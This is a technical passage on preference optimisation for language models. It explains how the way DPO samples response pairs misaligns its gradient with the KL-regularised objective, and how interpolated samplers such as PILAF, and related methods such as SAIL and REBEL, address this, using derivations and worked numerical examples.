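For larger errors, the slope at the implicit gap is only a rough guide, because the relevant factor is the average slope between the implicit and the oracle gap. Before training, all implicit gaps are zero, but a pair with an oracle gap of 4 gets a weight of 0.482, about half of what a slope of 0.25 would give it. The two gradients are therefore nearly aligned at the start only if the oracle gaps are small too. If the implicit gap is 4 and the oracle gap is 1, the reward error is −3 and the weight is −0.251. The factor is then 0.084, which is nearly five times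 the local slope and about a third of the factor at gap zero. Plain sampling thus corrects an exaggerated preference better than the table suggests.

Shi and colleagues use the same averaging argument in their convergence proofs. The factor is at most 1/4 and stays above the smallest slope between the two gaps, so it is always positive, and each pair taken alone pushes its implicit gap in the right direction. The mismatch arises when the pairs' gradients are added together. Shi and colleagues also assume oracle rewards between 0 and 1, so near the optimum every slope lies between 0.197 and 0.25, and the mismatch is fairly mild.

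The gaps in a real language model are harder to estimate. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 4 requires the two log ratios to differ by 40, or 0.2 per token for 200-token responses. The plain-sampling model that Feng and colleagues trained in rounds reached a KL divergence of 35.20, so the log ratio of its own responses averaged about 35. But the gap depends on how much that ratio varies between responses to the same prompt, which can't be determined from the average.

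### A step that lowers both the loss and the objective

An invented example shows that the mismatch can reverse the direction of an update. It has two prompts, A and B, and $\beta=1$. Each prompt has two possible responses, which are equally likely under the current policy. The policy has a single parameter $t$, currently zero. Raising $t$ increases the implicit gap on A and decreases the gap on B, each by the same amount as the change in $t$.

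| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward gap | 0 | 4 |
| Oracle reward gap | 0.5 | 5 |
| Reward error | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability error | 0.122 | 0.011 |

Both gaps are too small, but raising $t$ widens the gap for A and narrows the gap for B. B matters more when the gaps are weighted by the reward errors, so lowering $t$ would raise $J$. DPO with plain sampling instead weights them by the probability errors, which make A matter about eleven times as much as B, so it raises $t$, and this step lowers both the loss and $J$.

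Further training doesn't fix this, because DPO settles at $t\approx0.41$, where the probability errors balance, while $J$ is highest at $t=-0.25$. The final policy therefore has a lower $J$ than the policy at $t=0$. The example exaggerates the conflict, since a language model has billions of parameters and far more freedom. But it still shares those parameters between prompts, so a step that helps one pair can hurt another.

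Dividing each weight in the loss by its slope would make the average gradient correct to first order, but each label's contribution would become very noisy. At an implicit gap of 4, a label that favours the unexpected response normally has weight 0.98. After the division it has weight 56. Such labels are rare, so a small batch would usually contain none and occasionally be dominated by one. The interpolated sampler instead leaves the loss unchanged and draws large-gap pairs more often.

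### Why the optimum stays the same

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the mismatch doesn't have to change where training ends, because the reward errors and probability errors are all zero at $\pi^*$, and so both gradients are zero there. In the one-parameter example, no value of $t$ fits both prompts, so the model class doesn't contain $\pi^*$ and training ends elsewhere.

The sampler must also have *full support*, meaning that it gives every response a nonzero probability. A softmax policy has full support in theory because it never assigns exactly zero probability to a token, but decoding methods that cut off unlikely tokens remove this property. In practice, a response with probability $e^{-100}$ will almost certainly never be sampled.

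In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that the optimal DPO policy is the same for every full-support sampling distribution if and only if the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. They consider one prompt with a finite set of responses, unlimited labels, and pairs whose two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution.

The argument above proves one direction, with strict convexity ruling out a second optimum. For the converse, if a single policy is optimal under every sampler, it is optimal under one that almost always draws response $i$ or response $j$, so it must predict the true win rate between those two. The same is true of every other pair, so one set of implicit rewards reproduces all the win rates, which means the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues think real preferences almost never meet this condition,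 and without it the sampler affects the final policy even with unlimited data.

When labels are limited, the sampler also affects how far the trained policy lands from $\pi^*$. Feng and colleagues show that, with many labels $n$ and no reweighting of prompts, the covariance of the estimated parameters is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\sigma'(\Delta r^*)\,g\,g^\top\big]\Big)^{-1},$$

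where $g$ is the difference between the two responses' reward gradients at the optimum. The sigmoid slope appears again, this time at the oracle gap. For a single pair, estimating the reward gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 labels if the true gap is 0 and about 226 if it is 4. The low weight that DPO gives to large gaps therefore makes statistical sense, since labels on those pairs carry little information. It just isn't the weighting that makes $J$ rise fastest.

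### When the sampler depends on the policy

The DPO update treats the pairs as fixed even when they come from $\pi_\theta$. Shi and colleagues write this as a *stop-gradient* operator around the sampling distribution, which keeps its current value but treats it as a constant during differentiation. Ordinary training code has the same effect because generated responses enter the loss as fixed text.

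Writing $\ell$ for the loss on one labelled pair, the full derivative under plain sampling would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\;\nabla_\theta\log\big\{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^\ell\mid x)\big\}\Big].$$

Online DPO uses only the left-hand term. The right-hand term would lower the average loss by making the policy more likely to generate pairs whose labels it already predicts well.

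*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty et al., 2024) keeps this extra term. It argues that online methods suffer from a distribution shift because they ignore how the responses depend on the reward being learned. It starts from a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The outer problem finds the reward function that best explains the preference labels, and the inner problem finds the best KL-regularised policy for that reward, which then generates the pairs to be labelled. Solving this directly would require second derivatives and matrix inverses that are infeasible to compute for models with billions of parameters. But each reward function corresponds to a policy through the same formula that DPO uses, so *SAIL* substitutes the policy for the reward and obtains a single objective. The gradient of this objective is the two-term expression above, with the sign reversed because *SAIL*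 maximises the log-likelihood.

Keeping the extra term makes the update a true gradient of the online loss, but doesn't bring the update closer to the gradient of $J$. Before training, every pair has loss $\log 2$, so the extra term averages to zero. At $\pi^*$ the usual DPO term is zero and the extra term generally isn't, so the full update moves the policy away from the optimum.

For example, a prompt might have two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta=1$ and an oracle gap of 1. The best policy, $\pi^*$, generates the better response 73% of the time, but the full online loss is lowest at an implicit gap of about 0.8, where the policy generates it 69% of the time. A pair of identical responses always has loss 0.693, while a mixed pair averages 0.582 at $\pi^*$, so generating mixed pairs more often lowers the average loss. The stop-gradient convention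 removes this effect and correctly makes the update at $\pi^*$ zero.

Ding and colleagues report clear improvements over iterative baselines with little extra computation. Their method also varies where the responses and preference labels come from, and some versions have the model label its own pairs, so a gain over DPO isn't enough to conclude that the extra gradient term helps.

The term also makes optimisation harder to analyse. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the SAIL objective for log-linear policies, whose scores are linear in the parameters. With fixed pairs, the DPO loss for such policies is convex everywhere. With the extra term, Wu and colleagues guarantee that the corresponding maximised objective is strongly concave only within a radius $B$ of the starting policy, where $\beta B$ is below about 0.174. They assume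 that each response's feature vector has length at most 1, so the guarantee covers only policies whose implicit gaps are all below about 0.35.

To extend the guarantee, Wu and colleagues add a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the reverse of the divergence in $J$. A large enough penalty makes the objective strongly concave over a bounded set of parameters, and they prove that projected gradient steps converge to the penalised objective's maximum in that set. The policy at that maximum need not be $\pi^*$. In their experiments on simulated control tasks and language models, the penalised version outperforms the original SAIL.

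## How interpolated sampling aligns the two gradients

Under plain sampling, the DPO gradient weights each pair by roughly its reward error times the slope of the sigmoid at the implicit gap, so pairs with wide gaps get too little weight. Feng and colleagues keep the loss unchanged and sample those pairs more often. For example, to offset the difference in slope, the sampler must scale up the probability of a pair with a slope of 0.02 by ten times the factor it uses for a pair with a slope of 0.2. T-PILAF is the exact version of their sampler, and PILAF is the simplified version for language models.

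Drawing pairs this way looks hard, because the gap depends on both responses at once. An identity makes it possible:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=(1+e^{z})(1+e^{-z})=2+e^{z}+e^{-z}.$$

When $z$ is the gap $r_\theta(x,y^a)-r_\theta(x,y^b)$, each exponential splits into one factor for $y^a$ and one for $y^b$. The required distribution is therefore a mixture of pair distributions, and within each, the two responses are independent.

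### The two tilted policies

T-PILAF tilts the current policy up and down by the exponential of its implicit reward:

$$\pi_\theta^{+}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z^+(x)},\qquad \pi_\theta^{-}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z^-(x)}.$$

The constants $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ make the probabilities sum to one. Since the implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log ratio, both policies are normalised products of powers:

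$$\pi_\theta^{+}\propto\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta},\qquad \pi_\theta^{-}\propto\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}.$$

The upward-tilted policy $\pi_\theta^+$ amplifies the changes training has made to the reference policy, and $\pi_\theta^-$ partly reverses them. At $\beta=0.1$ the tilt is small: $\pi_\theta^+$ raises the current policy to the power 1.1 and the reference to −0.1, while $\pi_\theta^-$ uses powers of 0.9 and 0.1. At $\beta=1$, $\pi_\theta^-$ is the reference policy.

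For each prompt, the sampler tosses a biased coin. With probability

$$p_0(x)=\frac{Z^+(x)Z^-(x)}{1+Z^+(x)Z^-(x)}$$

it draws $y^a$ from $\pi_\theta^+$ and $y^b$ from $\pi_\theta^-$. Otherwise it draws both from $\pi_\theta$. The training code then multiplies the loss for that prompt by

$$w(x)=\frac{1+Z^+(x)Z^-(x)}{\bar Z},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average of the numerator over prompts, so the weights average to one.

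The product $Z^+Z^-$ equals the average of $e^{\text{gap}}$ over plain pairs. It is 1 when all the gaps are zero and larger otherwise, so at least half of the pairs come from the tilted policies. Before training, the tilted policies are the same as the current policy, so T-PILAF is plain sampling.

### How the slope cancels

Adding up the two kinds of pairs gives the distribution

$$\mu(y^a,y^b\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^a\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^b\mid x)}{1+Z^+(x)Z^-(x)}\Big(1+e^{r_\theta(x,y^a)-r_\theta(x,y^b)}\Big).$$

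The order of the two responses doesn't matter for the gradient. Swapping them flips the sign of both the probability error and the gradient difference, so their product stays the same. Averaging over the two orders produces the sum from the identity:

$$\bar\mu(y^a,y^b\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^a\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^b\mid x)}{2\,\big(1+Z^+(x)Z^-(x)\big)}\Big(2+e^{\Delta r_\theta}+e^{-\Delta r_\theta}\Big)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y^a\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^b\mid x)}{2\,\big(1+Z^+(x)Z^-(x)\big)\,\sigma'(\Delta r_\theta)}.$$

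In an invented example, a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy is uniform, $\beta=1$ and the current policy is (0.9, 0.08, 0.02). Then $\pi_\theta^+$ is about (0.992, 0.008, 0.0005), $\pi_\theta^-$ is uniform, and the sampler uses these two policies for 71% of pairs.

| Pair | Implicit gap | 1 / slope | Share, plain sampling | Share, T-PILAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same response twice | 0 | 4.0 | 81.7% | 47.3% |
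| 2 and 3 | 1.39 | 6.3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.42 | 13.3 | 14.4% | 27.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 3.81 | 47.0 | 3.6% | 24.5% |

The pair with the widest gap becomes nearly seven times as common. Pairs of identical responses, whose labels have no effect on the policy, drop from more than four fifths of all pairs to less than half.

Putting $\bar\mu$ into the loss gradient, with the prompt weight removing $1+Z^+Z^-$, leaves an average over plain pairs:

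$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2\bar Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho;\;y^a,y^b\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta r_\theta)}{\sigma'(\Delta r_\theta)}\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^a)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^b)\big)\right].$$

For small errors the fraction is approximately $\Delta r^*-\Delta r_\theta$, which is the weight that the gradient of $J$ requires.

Shi and colleagues used the same identity earlier, for policies with a separate parameter for every response. They mix uniformly drawn pairs with pairs tilted by the implicit reward, and multiply the gradient of each kind by a coefficient that takes over the role of $p_0$ and $w$. The coefficient for uniform pairs is constant, while the one for tilted pairs changes with the policy during training. Each pair's total weight is then exactly $2+e^{\Delta r_\theta}+e^{-\Delta r_\theta}$. Because they start from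 the uniform distribution, however, the cancellation gives every pair of responses equal importance, however improbable the responses are. This suits their goal of shrinking all the reward errors quickly, but it doesn't produce the gradient of $J$, in which a pair counts in proportion to how often the policy would generate it.

### The theorem and its error term

The formal result is Theorem 4.1 in the paper by Feng and colleagues. With pairs from T-PILAF,

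$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{\beta}{\bar Z}\,\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)+T_2,$$

where $T_2$ collects everything beyond first order in the reward errors. The factor $\beta/\bar Z$ is a single positive number for the whole gradient, so it affects only the length of the step. Before training $\bar Z=2$, which recovers the factor $\beta/2$ of plain sampling, and $\bar Z$ grows as the implicit gaps widen.

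To bound $T_2$, suppose that the oracle and implicit rewards never exceed $R$ in absolute value and that the gradient of the implicit reward never exceeds $G$ in length. Then

$$\|T_2\|\le\frac{0.1\,(1+e^{2R})\,G}{\bar Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho;\;y^a,y^b\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[(\Delta r^*-\Delta r_\theta)^2\Big].$$

Because the bound on $T_2$ is quadratic in the errors, halving all the errors quarters the bound but only halves the main term, so the bound becomes small relative to the main term close to the optimum. Farther away, the exponential can make the bound large. The factor $0.1(1+e^{2R})$ is 0.84 at $R=1$, 5.6 at $R=2$ and about 2,200 at $R=5$, so for a single pair, the bound on the deviation is smaller than the reward error itself only if that error is below 1.2, 0.18 or 0.0005 respectively.

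The plain-sampling model with a KL divergence of 35.20 gives a rough idea of realistic values. At $\beta=0.1$, its implicit reward averages 3.52 over its own responses, so $R$ must be at least that large and the factor at least 114. The bound is pessimistic because it applies the smallest possible slope to every pair. Still, the theorem guarantees alignment only near the optimum and guarantees very little for a language model in the middle of training.

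The deviation also has a direction. Suppose the implicit gap is 4:

| Oracle gap | Reward error (weight in the gradient of $J$) | Weight under T-PILAF |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 3.9 | −0.1 | −0.105 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.67 |
| 1 | −3 | −14.2 |

T-PILAF corrects too weakly when the policy understates a preference, and the weight never rises above 1.02 however large the oracle gap is. If the policy exaggerates a preference, T-PILAF overcorrects, by a factor of nearly five in the last row. The sampler uses the slope at the implicit gap because the training code can compute it, while the oracle gap is unknown.

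Shi and colleagues address part of this problem with a rejection step. They assume oracle rewards between 0 and 1, so an implicit gap above 1 must be an overestimate. When a tilted pair has such a gap, they discard it with a probability that rises with the gap and is about 94% at a gap of 4. The pair's total weight then stops growing at about 5.1, whereas without rejection it would reach 56.6 at a gap of 4. They introduce the step for noisy gradients, where the policy can drift far enough to make the quadratic error unmanageable.

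### Two examples with three responses

The two examples below show how much the correction improves the direction of an actual step. They are independent calculations and don't come from either paper. Both have one prompt, three responses, a uniform reference policy, $\beta=1$ and one adjustable logit per response. Here the gradient of $J$ with respect to the logit of response $y$ is $\pi_\theta(y)$ times the amount by which the reward error $r^*-r_\theta$ for $y$ exceeds its average under the policy. The examples compare the gradient of $J$ with the negative loss gradient using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

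| | Large errors | Small errors, wide gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) |
| Implicit rewards | (0.74, −0.51, −1.20) | (0.99, −1.43, −2.81) |
| Oracle rewards | (1, 2, 0) | (0.99, −1.13, −3.11) |
| Cosine, plain sampling | 0.9995 (1.8°) | 0.985 (9.8°) |
| Cosine, T-PILAF | 0.9993 (2.2°) | 0.998 (4.0°) |

When the errors are large, T-PILAF is very slightly worse than plain sampling. The policy scores response 1 higher than response 2 by 1.25, while the oracle scores it lower by 1. The reward error is therefore −2.25, but T-PILAF weights the pair by −2.94. Plain sampling also distorts the weights, but this pair dominates the sum under both samplers, so both gradient directions are nearly correct.

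When the oracle rewards differ from the implicit ones by only (0, 0.3, −0.3), T-PILAF more than halves the angle between the two gradients. Scaled to length 1, the gradient of $J$ is (−0.57, 0.79, −0.22). Plain sampling gives (−0.66, 0.75, −0.09), so it pushes down the worst response much too weakly relative to the others. T-PILAF gives (−0.61, 0.78, −0.17). If these errors shrink tenfold, to (0, 0.03, −0.03), the angle for T-PILAF falls to about 0.5°, while plain sampling stays at 8°. The correction therefore helps when the errors are small and the gaps are wide, as expected from the error bound.

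The misalignment in these examples makes little difference, however, because a short step at a cosine of 0.985 still gains 98.5% of the largest possible increase in $J$ for a step of that length. Feng and colleagues also train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent history. The update then no longer points along the loss gradient, even if that gradient is perfectly aligned with the gradient of $J$.

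### The weight between prompts

The mismatch can be more harmful when prompts share parameters. In the earlier one-parameter example, plain sampling moved the parameter the wrong way because it gave prompt B (implicit gap 4) too little weight relative to prompt A (implicit gap 0). T-PILAF gives B the larger weight, as it should, with 0.64 for B and 0.49 for A, and the step raises $J$.

Most of this repair comes from the prompt weight $w(x)$, because a sampler can only rearrange pairs within a prompt. For prompt B, the share of pairs with two different responses rises from 50% to 93%, which is less than a doubling and already close to the maximum. Without the prompt weight, A would still count nearly six times as much as B, and the step would still lower $J$. The weight on B is 7.6 times the weight on A, which is enough to stop the step from lowering $J$.

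PILAF leaves out the prompt weight. The omission is harmless if $Z^+Z^-$ is similar for all prompts, as it is early in training, when every gap is close to zero. If training has widened the gaps on some prompts far more than on others, PILAF corrects the mismatch within each prompt but not between prompts.

### Reweighting plain pairs instead

Dividing the loss on each plain pair by the slope, while treating the slope as a constant during differentiation, gives the same expected gradient as T-PILAF up to a positive scale, including its second-order error. This method automatically balances the prompts correctly and doesn't need a new sampler, $Z^+$ or $Z^-$. The training code already computes the implicit rewards for the DPO loss, so the change takes about one line.

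The argument for changing the sampler has to be that it reduces the noise from rare labels with very large weights. Suppose that for every prompt the policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, and that labels come out about as the implicit rewards predict. About one in ten batches of 128 plain pairs would then contain a label favouring response 3 over response 1, with a weight of 46 after reweighting. With T-PILAF, about half of the batches would contain such a label, at an ordinary weight of 0.98.

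Over all pairs in this example, the reweighted gradient has 2.9 times the variance of the T-PILAF gradient on the same scale, so plain sampling would need 2.9 times as many labelled pairs for the same precision. The ratio depends on whether pairs with wide gaps also have large gradient differences. If gradient differences were unrelated to the gaps, the two methods would be equally noisy. In practice the gaps and gradient differences are probably related, if only because identical responses have zero gap and zero gradient difference.

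Which method is better then depends on how much labels cost relative to generation. If people provide the labels, needing fewer of them is a large saving. If a reward model provides them, reweighting may be the better choice, because generating a tilted response requires running both the current and the reference policy. Feng and colleagues compare PILAF with plain, hybrid and best-of-8 sampling, but not with reweighted plain pairs, so their experiments don't show which of the two is better. T-PILAF also relies on reweighting, through $w(x)$, and a few prompts with very wide gaps could make its gradient noisy in the same way. Drawing those prompts more often would avoid this.

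Another objection to drawing wide-gap pairs is that their labels may add little information. In the example above, T-PILAF uses a quarter of its labels to compare responses 1 and 3, although the policy already predicts the result with 98% confidence. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) argue in *Active Reward Modeling* that a good comparison dataset should balance exploration with pairs whose rewards differ moderately. Feng and colleagues themselves note that feedback is most informative when the two responses are similar in quality but have very different gradients.

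These views are compatible with the theorem. Near the optimum, the information in one label is proportional to the slope, and T-PILAF draws pairs in inverse proportion to the slope. It therefore collects more labels where each one is less informative, so that the total information about each pair follows the pair's importance in $J$. If the only goal were to learn the reward differences as precisely as possible from a fixed number of labels, there would be no particular reason to choose this allocation.

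### Regressing on reward differences

The mismatch comes from the sigmoid in the loss, so another remedy is to use a loss without one. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit the policy to reward differences by least squares. In each iteration they start from the latest policy $\pi_t$, draw two responses, obtain a numerical reward for each, and minimise

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^a\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^b\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^b\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y^a)-r(x,y^b)\big]\right)^2.$$

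Here $1/\eta$ plays the part of $\beta$. With the fixed reference in place of $\pi_t$ and the oracle reward for $r$, the first bracket becomes the implicit gap, and the gradient under plain sampling is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta r_\theta-\Delta r^*)^2\big]=-4\beta\,\nabla_\theta J.$$

This holds exactly for errors of any size, without tilted policies or a second-order term. The published algorithm, however, penalises divergence from the previous iteration's policy rather than from the original reference. At the start of an iteration, its gradient is therefore proportional to the gradient of expected reward alone, with no pull towards the original reference unless the reward itself includes a penalty for diverging from it.

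The drawback of interpolated sampling is that it needs reward values. A person who prefers the Notre-Dame answer to the countryside answer has not said by how much. One could estimate the gap by asking many people and inverting the sigmoid, but at an oracle gap of 4, even a rough estimate takes hundreds of labels per pair. If a reward model does the labelling, it already computes the values, and reducing each pair to a winner and a loser discards the size of the gap.

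Gao and colleagues compared their loss with iterative DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Both methods drew two responses per prompt from the current policy and used the same reward model, so the comparison mostly isolates the loss. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 |
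| 1.4B | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 |
| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| 2.8B | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

Win rates rose by 7 to 8 points, with standard deviations of about 1.4 points across three training runs. Drift from the reference also increased slightly. Better gradient alignment is only one possible explanation, because REBEL also received more information about each pair than DPO did. The DPO labels came from the reward difference, and if the higher-scoring response always won, the labels were deterministic, which put DPO at a further disadvantage.

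In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each loss on the same best-of-5 and worst-of-5 pairs. After one iteration, REBEL had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 48.3%, against 44.9% for DPO. On Arena-Hard the two were almost equal, at 34.5 and 34.0. Two further iterations of REBEL raised its AlpacaEval win rate to 49.7% but lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0.

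Their theory also raises the question of whether the gradient of $J$ is the best target for T-PILAF. Approximating the log probabilities as linear in the parameters and solving the regression in a single step gives the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes rather than by how far the parameters move. It generally points in a different direction from the plain gradient of $J$, which is the steepest direction only under the ordinary distance between parameter vectors. That distance depends on how the model is parameterised. Aligning the gradient of the loss with the gradient of $J$ is reasonable, but other directions also raise $J$, and some may do so faster.

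### Separate reward models and PPO

In Appendix F, Feng and colleagues extend the sampler to RLHF with a separate reward model and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Developers collecting new comparisons to improve the reward model could draw responses from the current policy tilted by $e^{r}$ and $e^{-r}$, where $r$ is now the reward model's output. For practical use, Feng and colleagues propose the same combinations of the current and reference policies as in PILAF.

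The theorem also holds if PPO has found the exact best policy for the current reward model. The policy is then a function of the reward model's parameters, and a gradient step on the reward model's loss moves those parameters in the direction that raises $J$, again up to a second-order error. Real PPO runs stop before reaching that policy, so the log ratio between the current and the reference policy does not equal the reward divided by $\beta$. As a result, the practical version tilts by the wrong amount and the slope no longer cancels exactly. The paper's experiments cover only DPO, so they don't test how much this matters.

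## Sampling from interpolated policies with a language model

T-PILAF tilts the probabilities of whole responses. Its constants $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ are sums over every possible response, which are infeasible to compute for a language model. The model only gives next-token probabilities, so a practical sampler has to apply the tilt one token at a time and without the constants, as PILAF does.

### The algorithm

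Each step of PILAF works as follows:

1. Draw a set of prompts from the training data.
2. Toss a fair coin for each prompt. On heads, generate both responses from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. On tails, generate one from the upward-tilted policy $\pi_\theta^+$ and the other from the downward-tilted policy $\pi_\theta^-$.
3. Ask the labeller which response is better.
4. Update the current policy with the ordinary DPO loss on the labelled pairs, leaving the reference policy fixed.

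These steps cover both online and iterative DPO, and the number of prompts drawn in step 1 determines which one is run. Only the tails branch of step 2 differs from plain sampling.

To generate from the tilted policies, Feng and colleagues mix *logits*, the scores that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and normalises them into probabilities. If $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the two policies after the same prompt and partial response, the next token comes from

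$$\pi_\theta^+:\ \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \pi_\theta^-:\ \mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Adding weighted logits multiplies powers of probabilities, so these policies are the products from T-PILAF applied to a single token. Only $\pi_\theta^-$ interpolates between the current policy and the reference, while $\pi_\theta^+$ extrapolates past the current policy, away from the reference. The weight $\beta$ is the KL penalty coefficient, so there is no new hyperparameter to tune.

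Suppose the current policy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. At $\beta=0.1$, the first token's score under $\pi_\theta^+$ is $0.6^{1.1}\times0.3^{-0.1}\approx0.643$. The other two scores are 0.291 and 0.090. Dividing by their sum, 1.024, gives probabilities of 0.628, 0.285 and 0.087. The same calculation for $\pi_\theta^-$ gives 0.571, 0.315 and 0.114. Training had doubled the first token's probability, and $\pi_\theta^+$ raises it slightly further while $\pi_\theta^-$ moves it slightly back towards the reference.

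*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mixing for another purpose, and shows that the powers can also be read as a change in KL weight. If a policy is optimal for some reward at KL weight $\beta$, then raising it to the power $\lambda$ and the reference to the power $1-\lambda$ gives the optimal policy for the same reward at KL weight $\beta/\lambda$. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. At $\beta=0.1$, each of PILAF's tilted pairs therefore compares responses from two policies that are optimal for the current implicit reward, one at a KL weight of about 0.091 and the other at about 0.111.

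### A stronger tilt

The practical sampler of Shi and colleagues also mixes logits, but with much larger weights. Their theory starts from uniformly drawn responses, which for a language model would be random strings of tokens. To find a better base distribution, they bound the shortfall in the true objective for a prompt:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\theta)\le\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\;y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)-\big(r_\theta(y)-r_\theta(y')\big)\Big].$$

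The errors that matter most involve responses likely under $\pi^*$ or $\pi_\theta$. Since $\pi^*$ is unknown, they choose $\pi_\theta^{2\beta}$, normalised, as the base, and then sample at temperature $2\beta$. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises probabilities to the power $1/T$, so the two tilted policies become

$$\left[\pi_\theta^{2\beta}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\pm\beta}\right]^{1/(2\beta)}=\pi_\theta^{\,1\pm1/2}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\mp1/2}.$$

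The untilted base becomes $\pi_\theta$ itself, so the remaining pairs are plain ones. The powers no longer contain $\beta$. In the token example they give:

| Tilted policy | Power of current policy | Power of reference | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILAF, up ($\beta=0.1$) | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.628, 0.285, 0.087 |
| PILAF, down ($\beta=0.1$) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.571, 0.315, 0.114 |
| Shi and colleagues, up | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.728, 0.223, 0.050 |
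| Shi and colleagues, down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.449, 0.367, 0.184 |

The two methods have the same tilted policies at $\beta=0.5$, where the temperature $2\beta$ is 1. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponent of the tilt is five times as large as the one that cancels the sigmoid slope. A tilted pair with an implicit gap of 1 then gets a factor of $e^5\approx148$, but cancelling the slope requires $e\approx2.7$. The theory motivates this sampler but doesn't establish gradient alignment or fast convergence for it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of base is fairly free. Starting from $\pi_\theta^{\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$, the same derivation yields one response from the current policy and one from the reference, which is hybrid sampling.

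Strong extrapolation is also risky for rare tokens. For example, if a token has probability 0.001 under the current policy and $10^{-8}$ under the reference, PILAF's upward tilt multiplies its score by about 3, while the stronger tilt multiplies it by 316, making it a serious candidate for sampling. The logits of such improbable tokens are probably not very reliable, so some of these increases will reflect noise.

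For the share of tilted pairs, Shi and colleagues replace the changing coefficients of their theory with a fixed ratio of plain to tilted pairs,

$$2:\big(e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}\big).$$

This would be the right division if every pair had an implicit gap of $r_{\max}$. In their experiments, they also multiply the reward model's score difference by $r_{\max}$ before converting it into a preference probability. They train on that probability directly instead of drawing a winner. As $r_{\max}$ goes to infinity, the labels become deterministic and plain pairs disappear.

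The settings they report don't follow the formula. With $r_{\max}=4$ on the Safe-RLHF dataset, the formula gives 96% tilted pairs, but they used 70%. With $r_{\max}=1$ on the Iterative-Prompt dataset, it gives 61%, but they used 100%. They say they did not tune these values extensively. They used only tilted pairs on Iterative-Prompt, although tilted pairs alone did not bring stable gains in their small simulations.

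### Tilting tokens is different from tilting responses

Multiplying the token-level probabilities of $\pi_\theta^+$ gives the probability of a whole response under the practical sampler:

$$q^+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{\prod_t Z_t^+(x,y_{<t})}.$$

The exact policy has the same numerator but divides it by a single constant $Z^+(x)$. Here, each token has its own normalising constant, which depends on the tokens before it. The two policies would be identical if the product of these constants were the same for every response, but it generally varies.

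For small $\beta$, $\log Z_t^+$ is approximately $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. This is also the average amount the next token adds to the implicit reward when the current policy generates it. Token-level sampling therefore cancels the average gain at each position and adjusts each token's probability only by how its own gain compares with that average. It can favour a token because training has raised that token's probability, but not because the text that usually follows has a high implicit reward.

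An invented example shows how much this can matter. A response opens with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5 under both policies. After A, the two policies assign identical probabilities. After B, they differ at 20 positions. Each of these positions has two possible tokens, and the current policy gives probability 0.9 to the one that the reference policy gives 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, responses that open with B have an average implicit reward of about 3.5, while those that open with A have an implicit reward of 0.

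| Policy | Probability of opening with B |
|---|---|
| Current policy | 50% |
| Exact $\pi_\theta^+$ | 97.5% |
| Exact $\pi_\theta^-$ | 3.5% |
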